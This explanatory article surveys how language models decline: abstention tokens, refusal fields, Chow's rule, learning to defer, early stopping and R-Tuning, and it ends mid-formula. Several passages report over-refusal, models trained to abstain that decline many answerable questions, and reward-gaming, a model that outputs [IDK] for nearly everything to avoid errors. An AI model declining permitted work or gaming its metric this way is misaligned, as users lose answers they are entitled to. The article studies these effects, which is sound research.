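# Abstention tokens and verbal refusals: how language models signal that they decline

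## What are the ways in which a language model can decline?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Such models power chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as programs that sort mail, fill in forms or operate other software. Sometimes a model should not answer, because it lacks the information, the question has no answer, or a rule forbids the request. A model declines when it withholds the requested answer or action for any reason.

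A language model can decline with a verbal refusal, which is written in ordinary prose, as in "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". It can also use structured abstention, a fixed signal that software can read without interpreting prose, such as a reserved symbol, an empty field in a form, or a status code. The difference matters most to the operator, the person or company that deploys the model and sets its instructions and thresholds. After the model declines, the operator's software has to take another step, such as searching a database or calling a colleague, and it can only do so if it detects that the model has declined.

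### Tokens, probabilities and thresholds

Language models read and write tokens. According to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, a token can be a single character or a full word, and 100 tokens come to about 75 English words. "Red", "red" and "red" with a space before it can be three different tokens. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary.

At every step the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. Course notes from Calvin University compare this step to a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, with one category per vocabulary item. A function named softmax then turns the scores z into probabilities that add up to 1:

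P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

In an example from *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024), a language model is given the words "Thanks for all the" and assigns a probability to "fish" and to every other possible next word. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The model answers a question in the same way, by continuing the text after the question.

The operator can add a rule that uses these probabilities to decide when the model declines. Suppose that the vocabulary includes a special token [IDK], for "I don't know", and that a model has to name the winner of a tournament. Its next-token probabilities (invented here) are 0.24 for "Spain", 0.21 for "France", 0.18 for "Argentina", 0.15 for [IDK] and 0.22 for all other tokens combined. Software that always takes the most likely token prints "Spain". If the operator instead has the model decline whenever the probability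 of [IDK] exceeds 0.10, it declines, even though its probabilities haven't changed. With a threshold of 0.20, it answers "Spain" again.

The software can also apply a threshold to the answer, accepting "Spain" only if its probability is above, say, 0.5. *I Don't Know* (Cohen, Dobler et al., 2024) uses a rule like this as a baseline for evaluating its [IDK] token. Raising the threshold on the answer produces more declines, whereas raising the threshold on [IDK] produces fewer.

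In both cases, 0.24 is the probability of a word, which is not exactly the probability of a fact. If the model could just as well have begun "The winner was Spain", part of the probability of that answer is assigned to the token "The".

### Abstaining, refusing and deferring

A language model abstains when it declines because the answer is unknown, uncertain or impossible to give, and it refuses when it declines because the request breaks a rule or policy. To study why models decline, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote pairs of prompts on shared templates. One template asks for somebody's phone number. If the person is fictional, there is no number to give, whereas if the person is real and the number is private, the model may be able to give it but should not.

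Papers use these terms differently. Son and colleagues call both cases "refusal" and label them "knowledge-based" or "safety-based". *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), instead uses "abstention" for any refusal to answer and separates three grounds for it, which are the query, the model's knowledge and human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the same three grounds separately. The ground matters in practice because it determines what should happen next. An ambiguous question should lead to a clarifying question and missing knowledge to a search, but neither helps with a forbidden request.

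Deferring means declining and passing the case to a person or another system. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) distinguish learning to defer from learning to reject. A system that learns to reject is penalized for each withheld answer, and what happens to the case afterwards is not modeled. A system that learns to defer also counts the errors of the expert who takes over. The best rule is then to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the penalty for asking. Suppose a model errs on 30% of some type of case and the penalty for asking is equivalent to 10 percentage points. Deferring to an expert who errs on 5% is worthwhile, but deferring to one who errs on 25% is not, even though that expert is better than the model. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes deferral as a routing or escalation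 decision rather than simply an abstention.

### One question in six forms

Suppose a user asks a language model which team won the men's football World Cup in the summer of 2026. The model's training data end in June 2025 and it cannot search the web, so it cannot have read the answer. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) generated training questions of this type from news articles published after a model's cutoff. The table gives six ways the model might decline to answer.

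| Form | What comes back | Who produces the signal | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "I have no information about events after June 2025." | The model | The user; software only by interpreting the prose |
| "Unknown" option | "E", where E stands for "unknown" | The model | A scoring script or the operator's program |
| Reserved token | [IDK] | The model; the serving software may apply a threshold | The serving software |
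| Escape value in JSON | {"winner": null} | The model, inside a format that the serving software enforces | The operator's program |
| Tool call | report_no_answer("after training data") | The model | The operator's code, which runs the tool |
| API field | "status": "declined", next to the answer text | The serving software, a separate classifier or the model | The operator's program |

A written sentence is the most flexible way to decline and the least uniform. Wen and colleagues list five kinds of expression that count as abstaining. The model may state that it cannot assist, dispute the question, set out several perspectives without choosing, answer cautiously with a disclaimer, or admit that it lacks the knowledge. Some replies disclaim knowledge and then give an answer anyway, for example by saying that the model doesn't know who won and then guessing Spain. Wen and colleagues class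 these as partial abstention. A program that sorts such replies needs keyword rules or a second model to read them. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how models handle unanswerable questions, uses a second model and gives it written instructions on what counts as abstaining.

A prompt can list the possible answers by letter and reserve one letter for "unknown". The model already has a token for that letter, so the option requires no training, but it suits only questions whose possible answers can be listed in advance.

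An abstention token is a vocabulary item used only for declining. Cohen and colleagues add [IDK] to the vocabulary with a random embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model), so the token has no meaning until the model is trained to use it. In their example, a model completing "Paris is the capital of" should produce [IDK] if it would otherwise write "Germany", but not if it would write "France". The serving software, which runs the model and passes on its output, recognises the token by its number and can remove it before the user sees the text.

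Jain and colleagues trace such tokens to tags in machine translation and to control codes, which are short pieces of text that a developer places before a passage so that the model learns to write in the corresponding style or on the corresponding subject. A developer or user normally supplies a control code, whereas the model itself predicts abstention tokens, as it does the tokens that open a call to an outside tool.

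JSON is a plain-text format of named fields that programs use to exchange data. With OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a developer supplies a schema, which describes the permitted fields and values, and the service makes the model's output conform to it. Every field is required, but the developer can allow null as a value. The documentation also suggests telling the model to return empty parameters when the input does not suit the task. Null and its equivalents are escape values, which let the model decline to fill in an answer. In a field for the winning team, null could mean either that the model did not know the winner or that it found there was none, whereas a named value such as insufficient_evidence makes the reason clear. A schema with no escape value pushes the model towards naming a team.

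A model can decline through a tool call, in which it writes the name of a function and its arguments for other code to run. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that a Claude model's response ends with the marker tool_use, the customer's program runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model. Its example is a weather lookup, but an operator could also offer tools such as report_no_answer or ask_a_colleague. Tool calls suit deferring well because the call can pass the case to whoever handles it next. They also depend on the operator's code, because the model only makes the request.

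The last form is a signal outside the text. An operator's program uses an API (application programming interface) to send requests to the company that runs the model, and each response contains other fields alongside the text. The refusal fields that providers document would not flag an "I don't know" on the World Cup question, because they concern safety. OpenAI's field marks refusals on safety grounds, and in Anthropic's API the stop reason "refusal" comes from safety classifiers, which are separate from the model that writes the answer. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier that intervenes produces the stop reason, a failed check on the input produces an error code, and a refusal by the model itself arrives as standard text. An operator who wants a field for ignorance has to build one, for instance by having the serving software write "declined" whenever [IDK]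 passes its threshold.

That arrangement combines two forms, and most real systems combine several. Jain and colleagues place a [refuse] or [respond] token in front of an ordinary sentence, so that software reads the token and the user reads the sentence. The refusal field in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) contains a complete apology in prose. Anthropic's stop reason comes with a policy category, such as "cyber", and a one-line explanation. Combined forms can also contradict each other, since training makes a declining sentence likely after [refuse] but, as Jain and colleagues caution, does not guarantee one.

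### Calibration

A threshold of 0.5 means something definite only if the probabilities match what happens. Calibration is the agreement between stated or computed probabilities and actual frequencies. When a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on many days, writes Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, it should rain on roughly 70% of them. Likewise, a calibrated model gets seven out of ten answers right among those it gives with confidence 0.7. If it gets only four right, it is overconfident at that level. Formally, for every confidence c:

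P(answer is correct | confidence = c) = c

Expected calibration error condenses the mismatch into one number. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) credits the measure to Naeini and colleagues. The analyst sorts n predictions by confidence into bins of equal width. In each bin B_m, the analyst takes the gap between the share of correct answers (acc) and the average confidence (conf), then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

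ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Pavlovic works through nine pictures that a model labels as cat, dog or toad. With five bins, two stay empty and the others look like this:

| Confidence | Predictions | Share correct | Average confidence | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.045 | 0.0100 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.063 | 0.0278 |
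| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.867 | 0.200 | 0.0667 |

The last column adds up to about 0.104; a perfectly calibrated model would score 0. Most of the error comes from the top bin, where the model averaged 87% confidence and got two pictures out of three right.

The expected calibration error depends on the number of bins. Sorting the same nine predictions into ten bins instead of five raises it to about 0.18 (with the prediction at exactly 0.70 in the lower bin). A model can also have a low error and still be useless for deciding when to decline. Pavlovic imagines ten pictures, seven of them cats, and a model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7. Its expected calibration error is 0, but every picture gets the same confidence, so any threshold either accepts all ten answers or rejects all ten. For a threshold to work, the probabilities must also differ between the cases the model gets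 right and the cases it gets wrong.

An answer key is enough to check a model's confidence in "Spain", which concerns whether Spain won. The probability of a [refuse] token concerns whether the request calls for declining, so someone must judge which requests a model ought to decline before that probability can be checked.

### Five standards of comparison

Jain and colleagues compare methods of controlling refusals by asking, among other things, whether a method notifies anyone of the refusal, distinguishes reasons for it, yields a probability and can be adjusted without retraining. The same questions apply to declining in general, along with one about abuse of the signal.

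Adjustability is the operator's ability to make a trained model decline more or less often, ideally with a separate setting for each kind of request. Setting the rate too low leads to wrong answers, and setting it too high leads to over-refusal, which is declining requests the model should have answered. Calibration, the second standard, determines whether the operator can choose the rate from the model's confidence scores or has to find it by trial and error.

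A decline is detectable if software can reliably recognize it when the response arrives, without interpreting prose. It is auditable if a reviewer who opens the logs a month later can find it, learn whether the model or a classifier produced it, and see the reason for it. A signal can be easy to detect and still be missed in an audit. Anthropic warns that its refusals arrive as successful responses, so an operator who monitors only error rates will not see them, and a refused request in a batch job comes back with the result "succeeded".

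A signal resists gaming to the extent that it keeps its meaning when a model is rewarded for using it. A model that produces [IDK] for almost every question makes very few errors, so it would rank near the top on a score that counts only errors. Cohen and colleagues point out that such a model is not helpful, so they also count how many questions the model still answers correctly.

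## When is declining the better choice?

An operator needs a single scale to weigh correct answers against errors. A common one gives 1 point for a correct answer, subtracts λ points for a wrong answer and gives 0 for abstaining. With λ = 4, one error cancels out four correct answers.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that the model's answer has probability p of being correct. Answering earns 1 point with probability p and loses λ points with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

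p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

Abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore the better choice exactly when (1 + λ)p − λ is above 0, which means

p > λ / (1 + λ)

This is Chow's rule, from a 1970 analysis of pattern recognition, the task of sorting inputs such as scanned letters into classes. In that setting, the machine rejects an input when its most likely class has a probability below a threshold. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, apply the rule to language models with the scores used here.

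With λ = 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. Suppose a model would answer five questions correctly with probabilities 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The expected scores for answering them are 0.75, 0.5, −0.5, −1 and −2.5. A model that answers all five is expected to score −2.75, while one that answers the first two and abstains on the rest is expected to score 1.25. Abstaining is better on the 0.7 question even though the answer would probably be right, because on ten such questions the model would on average gain 7 points and lose 12.

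When λ = 0, the threshold is 0 and guessing never hurts. Che and colleagues, following a 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues, partly blame hallucination (confident false statements by language models) on training and tests that grade answers only as right or wrong. The formula can also be used to find λ from a chosen threshold. An operator who wants answers only above 90% certainty is treating one error as nine times as bad as a correct answer is good.

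The derivation assumes p is known, but a real system can only estimate it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. Suppose a model estimates p at 0.85 for every answer to a set of history and chemistry questions, but is right on 90% of the history questions and 70% of the chemistry questions. At λ = 4, history answers gain half a point on average and chemistry answers lose half a point. All of them clear the threshold of 0.8, and no other single threshold can separate them because their estimates are the same. The paper's remedy is a separate threshold for each class, which in this example would mean a stricter one for chemistry.

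Chow's rule describes the best decision under these scores. A model trained with the scores as rewards may not learn to follow the rule, and Che and colleagues show that such a model can drift towards declining everything. A model that only reads the scores in its prompt may not follow the rule either.

### Coverage and selective accuracy

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) uses the term "selective classification" for classification with an option to reject. A selective classifier consists of a classifier f, which produces an answer f(x) for each input x, and a selection function g, which determines whether the system gives that answer. The system outputs f(x) if g(x) is 1 and, in the wording of *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, "I don't know" if g(x) is 0.

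Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. Selective accuracy is the share of correct answers among the inputs it answers. For a random input X with correct label Y:

coverage = P(g(X) = 1)

selective accuracy = P(f(X) = Y | g(X) = 1)

Many papers report selective risk instead. When answers are simply right or wrong, this is 1 minus selective accuracy.

The table applies Chow's rule to the same five questions with different penalties. The last two columns give expected values.

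| λ | Threshold | Questions answered | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 69.0% | 3.45 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 | 80% | 78.8% | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 60% | 85.0% | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2 | 40% | 92.5% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1 | 20% | 95.0% | 0.45 |

El-Yaniv and Wiener call this exchange the risk-coverage trade-off. Declining raises selective accuracy only if the system declines the questions it is more likely to get wrong. A system that declined three of the five at random would also have 40% coverage, but its expected selective accuracy would stay at 69%.

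A system can avoid errors altogether under strong assumptions. El-Yaniv and Wiener analyze a learner with a finite list of candidate rules, one of which labels every input correctly. The learner discards every candidate that conflicts with its training data and answers only where all the remaining candidates agree. The correct rule is always among them, so every answer is correct, and coverage approaches 100% as the training data grow. Nobody can write down such a list for the questions people ask a language model, so in practice some errors remain at any useful coverage.

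Operators often have a target accuracy in mind rather than a penalty. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts Chow's cost-based approach with one that maximizes coverage while keeping selective risk under a limit. If an operator requires an expected selective accuracy of 85%, the model can answer the first three of the five questions, because 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7 average 0.85. The third answer is well below the target, but the first two make up for it. An operator with λ = 4 would want the model to decline that third question, so a target for the average can allow individual answers that a penalty would rule out.

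### Three classifiers that can decline

These definitions don't specify how to obtain the selection function. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, add one to an existing classifier. The operator supplies a labeled sample, a maximum error rate and a confidence parameter, and the procedure looks for a selection function that keeps the selective risk under the maximum with high probability. The usual confidence score is the softmax response, the largest probability that the classifier assigns to any class. An operator can also aim for a given coverage, as *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes. For 90% coverage, the software sorts a held-out sample by confidence and sets the threshold just above the lowest tenth.

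*SelectiveNet* (2019), by the same two authors, builds the selection function into the network. One output predicts the label, and a second produces a number between 0 and 1. The network answers only if that number exceeds 0.5. A third output, used only during training, predicts labels for every example. Without it, the layers shared by all three outputs could overfit to the examples that the selection output already accepts.

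Deep Gamblers adds an "abstain" class. As *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) explains, a task with C classes becomes one with C + 1, and the probability of the extra class decides whether the system declines. An abstention token does the same to a language model's vocabulary. The training method treats the probabilities as bets. Money on the correct class pays out at fixed odds o, money on the abstain class comes back unchanged, and the rest is lost:

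loss = −log(o × P(correct class) + P(abstain))

Suppose the odds o are 2 and the network puts 0.5 on "cat", 0.1 on "dog", 0.1 on "toad" and 0.3 on abstaining. If the picture shows a cat, the gambler ends up with 2 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.3 times the stake. If it shows a dog, the gambler is left with 0.5 times the stake. The best bet is to keep the whole stake when no class has a true probability above 1/o, so odds of 2 correspond to a threshold of one half. The odds have the same role as the penalty λ in Chow's rule, although lower odds make the system more cautious.

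*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) compares these designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Its own method also has an abstain class and uses the model's predictions during training. The table gives each system's error rate, in percent, on the pictures it answered.

| Coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-Adaptive Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 | 6.05 |
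| 95% | 4.55 | 4.16 | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 1.93 |

Deep Gamblers has a dedicated output for declining, but at least part of its lead over the plain threshold must come from a better classifier, because it is already ahead at 100% coverage, where no system declines anything. On 1,000 pictures, the plain classifier makes 68 errors, and declining 100 pictures removes 42 of them. Deep Gamblers starts with 61 errors and also removes about 42, so its head start accounts for its entire lead at 90% coverage. At 95% coverage, the head start accounts for about two thirds of the lead. SelectiveNet, which also has a dedicated output, starts level with the plain classifier and removes 46 errors, so its lead comes from better choices about which pictures to decline.

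A cleaner test keeps the trained network and changes only the signal that triggers declining. In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng and colleagues (2022) took networks with a selection output or an abstain class and used the softmax response of the ordinary classes to decide what to decline instead. This plain confidence threshold did better on the same networks, except on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the dedicated designs did well because their classifiers were better, not because of their selection mechanisms. Training with an abstain class can therefore be worthwhile even if the operator never uses the abstain probability.

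This result matters for evaluating abstention tokens. If a model trained to use an [IDK] token beats the original model with a confidence threshold, the improvement may come from the additional training rather than the token. A fair comparison applies the threshold to the token-trained model's answers. The result may not carry over fully from pictures to text, where the probability of an answer is spread over many wordings and plain confidence is harder to compute.

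### Passing the question on

Chow's rule gives declining a fixed value of 0, whereas the value of deferring depends on the fallback. If the fallback is correct with probability q and consulting it costs c points, deferring scores (1 + λ)q − λ − c in expectation. By the deferral rule of Soen and colleagues, the model should then answer the question itself when

p > q − c / (1 + λ)

The penalty λ now affects the decision only when consulting has a cost, because an error is equally bad whoever makes it. If consulting is free, whoever is more likely to be right should answer.

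Suppose the model in the five-question example, with λ = 4, can defer to a colleague who is right 85% of the time on each question, with 0.1 points deducted per consultation. Deferring a question then has an expected score of 0.15 points. The model should answer the first two questions itself and defer the other three, which raises the expected total from 1.25 to 1.70. If the colleague were right only 75% of the time, deferring would score −0.35 per question on average, and the model should leave the three questions unanswered.

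The fallback's skill usually varies from case to case, and learning to defer takes this into account. In the version that Mozannar and Sontag studied in 2020, the classifier has one extra output for deferring, and its training examples include the expert's predictions as well as the correct labels. If consulting the expert carries no penalty, a model with a 0.9 probability of answering a question correctly should defer to an expert with a 0.98 probability, even though 0.9 is well above Chow's threshold for λ = 4.

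An extra output is easier to justify for deferring to an expert than for plain abstaining. A classifier might read two X-rays with confidence 0.8 each, while the radiologist would be right with probability 0.95 on one and 0.6 on the other. A threshold on the classifier's confidence has to treat both alike, because that confidence concerns the diagnosis and carries no direct information about the radiologist. A separate output can learn the difference from past cases. The result of Feng and colleagues therefore does not settle how to build a system that defers. However, such an output depends on a particular expert's record, which may no longer be a good guide when somebody else takes over.

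### Stopping in the middle of an answer

A classifier decides once per input, but a language model produces its answer token by token and can go wrong at any point. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, study mathematics problems for which a model writes out its reasoning before giving the answer. Incorrect reasoning tends to run longer than correct reasoning, so finishing it wastes a lot of computation. Their method lets the system stop at any token. Deciding from the prompt alone would save the most computation, but the prompt gives little evidence about whether the answer will be correct, and waiting until the last token would save none.

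In their mathematical model, the vocabulary gains a stop action, ⊥. Choosing it ends the text and triggers a fallback, such as a human expert or a stronger model. A finished answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Stopping earns a fixed reward r⊥, above 0 and at most 1, which represents what the fallback is worth. The value V of an unfinished text is the expected reward if the model writes on to the end. With these rewards, V is the probability that the final answer will be correct. The rule is to stop as soon as

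V(text so far) < r⊥

This is Chow's rule with rescaled scores, applied at every token. Adding λ to each of the scores 1, −λ and 0 and then dividing by 1 + λ gives 1, 0 and λ/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 4 corresponds to a stopping reward of 0.8.

Davidov and colleagues prove that, if V is known exactly, the rule never does worse in expectation than finishing every answer or deciding from the prompt alone. It is also guaranteed to do no worse than a single check at a later, fixed position, but only if V cannot recover before the check once it has fallen below r⊥. Otherwise, waiting can provide useful information. Suppose that r⊥ is 0.5 and V has dropped to 0.45, but the next line will show whether an approach works, taking V to either 0.9 or 0 with equal probability. The rule stops at once and earns 0.5. A system that waited for the next line before deciding would earn 0.9 half the time and 0.5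 otherwise, or 0.7 on average.

In the experiments, a probe triggers the stop, instead of the model producing a stop token. The probe is a two-layer neural network that reads the language model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far. It adds roughly 10,000 parameters, compared with billions in the language model. To train it, the researchers had the model write complete solutions, marked each one as correct or incorrect, and taught the probe to predict that mark from every position in the text. When the probe's estimate falls below the threshold, the serving software ends the answer.

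The largest gains came on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The table shows the share of correct answers without abstention, then the selective accuracy of several methods that each decline 90% of the problems.

| Model | No abstention | Best method using the prompt alone | Best method at a fixed position | Stopping at any token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
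| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

Each system answers ten out of 100 problems. At λ = 4, Qwen's ten answers would score 5.5 points if it can stop at any token and −2.5 if it can stop only at the best fixed position, so answering is better than declining only with the first method. Phi-3's ten answers would score −8 even with that method, which is worse than declining all 100 problems. Declining this often also loses correct answers. Phi-3 solves about 16 of the 100 problems when it answers all of them, but only about 6 when it answers ten.

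On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, the two models start at 87% and 88% accuracy, which leaves less room for improvement. The system's accuracy on the problems it answers rises to 92% when it declines 10% of them all, and to 99% when it declines 90%.

One of the methods that performed worse than the probe resembles an abstention token. The researchers fine-tuned the language model with tokens for abstaining and not abstaining, and used the tokens' scores to decide whether to abstain. This often did no better than answering every problem, and letting the model write some of its solution first did not help much. A probe given only the prompt was the strongest of the prompt-only methods, so the hidden states held information about success that the token scores did not reflect. The comparison covers only one training recipe, so a token trained differently might perform better.

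An operator who wants more reliable answers should raise the threshold r⊥, which also saves more computation. Under the paper's rule, a higher r⊥ makes the system stop more often, so it finishes fewer doubtful answers. In the results, selective accuracy rises as the system declines more. The paper twice states the reverse, that a lower r⊥ gives higher selective accuracy, which contradicts both its rule and its results.

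An operator can set the threshold, r⊥, in two ways. The first is to choose the value that declines a target share of questions in a held-out sample. On new problems from the same test set, the actual share differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. This works even with a poorly calibrated probe, because only the order of its estimates matters. The second is to set r⊥ to the true worth of the fallback, which requires the estimates to be accurate probabilities. Davidov and colleagues found them somewhat miscalibrated.

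Stopping at any token saves less computation than deciding from the prompt alone, because the model has to write something first. When the system declined 10% of problems this way, it saved 63% to 86% as much computation as the prompt-only probe. When it declined 90%, it saved 92% to 95% as much. On average, it stopped in the first half of the solution.

The same method can make a model refuse. It was tested on sentence openings that invite toxic continuations, with a reward of 1 for a non-toxic sentence. When the method stopped a sentence early, a fixed refusal replaced the rest. Once the system declined 30% of the prompts, another language model rated all the remaining sentences non-toxic. The best alternative, which asked the model to assess itself, had to decline 60% of the prompts to achieve the same result.

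All these experiments use a single value of the stopping reward r⊥ for every question and every stage of the answer. Davidov and colleagues point out that a nearly finished solution may be worth completing even at moderate confidence, and suggest letting r⊥ depend on the text so far. It could then also reflect how well the fallback would handle the question, as in learning to defer.

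## How is a model taught to say that it does not know?

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with an output for the model to imitate, whereas reinforcement learning scores the model's own outputs. A set that pairs every question with its correct answer contains no examples of abstaining. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argue in *R-Tuning* that such a set teaches the model to guess whenever it doesn't know the answer.

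### Training on "I don't know"

R-Tuning sorts the training questions by whether the model already knows the answer. The researchers ask the model each question once. If the reply matches the correct answer, the question goes into a "certain" set; if not, it goes into an "uncertain" set. Because the split depends on what the model knows, a different model needs a new one.

The researchers then turn each question into a training text that contains the question, the correct answer, a query ("Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?") and either "I am sure" or "I am unsure". Suppose the model correctly names Paris as the capital of France but answers that Lee DuBridge, a physicist, worked in music. The text about Paris ends with "I am sure", while the text about DuBridge gives the correct answer, physics, and ends with "I am unsure". After training,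 the model answers a question first and then states whether it is sure.

A variant replaces the answer to every uncertain question with one of 16 phrases, such as "It is impossible to know," so the resulting model either answers or abstains. The table compares how this model and an ordinarily fine-tuned version of it perform on two benchmarks. ParaRel is a set of short factual questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

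| Model and test | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Coverage after training to abstain | Selective accuracy after training to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel | 66.5% | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU | 43.0% | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, MMLU | 33.3% | 9.6% | 46.4% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, MMLU | 21.1% | 5.8% | 22.0% |

On 100 ParaRel questions, the model trained to abstain gives about 38 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, against 67 and 33 after ordinary fine-tuning. It loses about 28 correct answers and avoids about 28 errors, so the training improves the score only if λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is above about 1. The model tends to answer the questions it is more likely to get right. Before any fine-tuning, LLaMA-13B got 41.5% of all the questions right, but 78.5% of those that the tuned model later chose to answer. The smallest model has little knowledge to draw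 on. It declines 94 of 100 multiple-choice questions and does no better than chance among four options on the other six.

In another variant, the researchers ask the model each training question ten times and mark the half with the most varied answers as uncertain. On ParaRel, the resulting confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than those from a single attempt. They also did better than scores based on how often an ordinarily tuned model's answers agreed when it was asked ten times at test time. An operator can therefore do the repeated questioning once, before training, instead of at every use.

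### Why the habit spreads to answerable questions

Zhang and colleagues also tested models on questions that have no answer, such as one about the lifespan of an invented animal, the "Leogoteo". LLaMA-7B declined 99% of the questions about invented things after R-Tuning, compared with 21% after ordinary fine-tuning. But those tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

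*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) repeated the recipe on Llama 3.2-3B, with an [IDK] token in place of the phrase, and included answerable questions. On three test sets, the model flagged 78% to 100% of the unanswerable questions and 87% to 94% of the answerable ones. It was right to flag some of the answerable questions, because a model of this size doesn't know many of the answers. But on the two sets for which the paper reports the figure, it flagged more than 70% of the answers it got right.

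*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) attributes such over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data. In a "static" conflict, two questions that are nearly the same to the model have opposite labels because it happened to get one right and the other wrong. A "dynamic" conflict arises because the model keeps learning during fine-tuning, so it may learn the answer to a question whose training label is still "I don't know". Filtering the examples to reduce static conflicts lowered over-refusal, and addressing both kinds improved overall results further.

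A single attempt is also a noisy test of knowledge. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* tested Llama 3.2-3B five times on each question. On HaluEval, a set of general questions, the model was wrong all five times on 48% of the questions, right all five times on 12%, and right some of the time on the other 40%. At those rates, a single attempt would on average put 69% of the questions into the uncertain set. About one question in five would then teach the model to doubt something it can sometimes answer.

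The side effect grows when the prompt contains unhelpful documents. Many systems search for documents and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, applied R-Tuning to Qwen-2.5-7B. They measured over-refusal as the share of questions the model declined, out of those it should have been able to answer from its own knowledge. The last column shows a remedy they tried, which adds irrelevant documents to the training examples. The training target is an answer if the model knows it without the documents, and "I don't know" otherwise.

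| Documents in the prompt | Over-refusal, original model | After R-Tuning | After training with irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| Ten irrelevant | 35.5% | 67.8% | 27.0% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0% | 6.6% | 17.1% |

R-Tuning also made the model decline more of the questions it should decline, from 26% to 65% with ten irrelevant documents. The tuned model's combined rate of correct answers and justified declines was higher than the original's when the prompt contained no useful document, and slightly lower when it contained one. The remedy reduced over-refusal with useless documents but increased it with a useful one. An operator whose search usually finds the right page might therefore get worse results after either kind of training.

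Some apparent effects of training come from the prompt. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for systems that search documents, includes Trust-Align 3B, a model fine-tuned to abstain. Trust-Align 3B had a correct abstention rate of 89.3%, compared with 35.7% for the model it was trained from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. With Trust-Align's prompt template and no training, the original model reached 75.7% and still attempted 75.9% of the answerable questions. The prompt alone thus produced about three quarters of the improvement in abstention and left far fewer answerable questions unanswered. *KARL* (2026) similarly reports that R-Tuning increased abstention but made a model considerably less accurate than prompting alone.

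The order of training also matters. Son and colleagues taught models both to abstain when they lacked knowledge and to refuse unsafe requests. Models that learned to refuse first gave substantially fewer correct answers and lost general ability. Teaching abstention first avoided this. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that later fine-tuning can also erode a model's ability to abstain, so developers need to test abstention, accuracy and general ability after each stage.

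### Training an [IDK] token

R-Tuning requires questions with known answers. Cohen and colleagues train their [IDK] token on ordinary text, in which the next token serves as the correct answer. They call it the gold token. Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss, −log P(gold), which is small when the model assigns the gold token a high probability. The target is then 1 for the gold token and 0 for all others. If the model's most likely token is wrong, [IDK]-tuning shifts part of that target to [IDK]:

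target = (1 − u) × gold + u × [IDK]

The uncertainty factor u, which Cohen and colleagues write as λ, depends on how far the gold token falls behind the model's top choice:

u = cap × (1 − P(gold) / P(top))

The cap is a number between 0 and 1, which they set to one half. Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of France", and after "of" the model gives "France" a probability of 0.2 and "Germany" 0.5. Then u = 0.5 × (1 − 0.2/0.5) = 0.3, so the target is 0.7 for "France" and 0.3 for [IDK]. The loss becomes

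−0.7 × log P(France) − 0.3 × log P([IDK])

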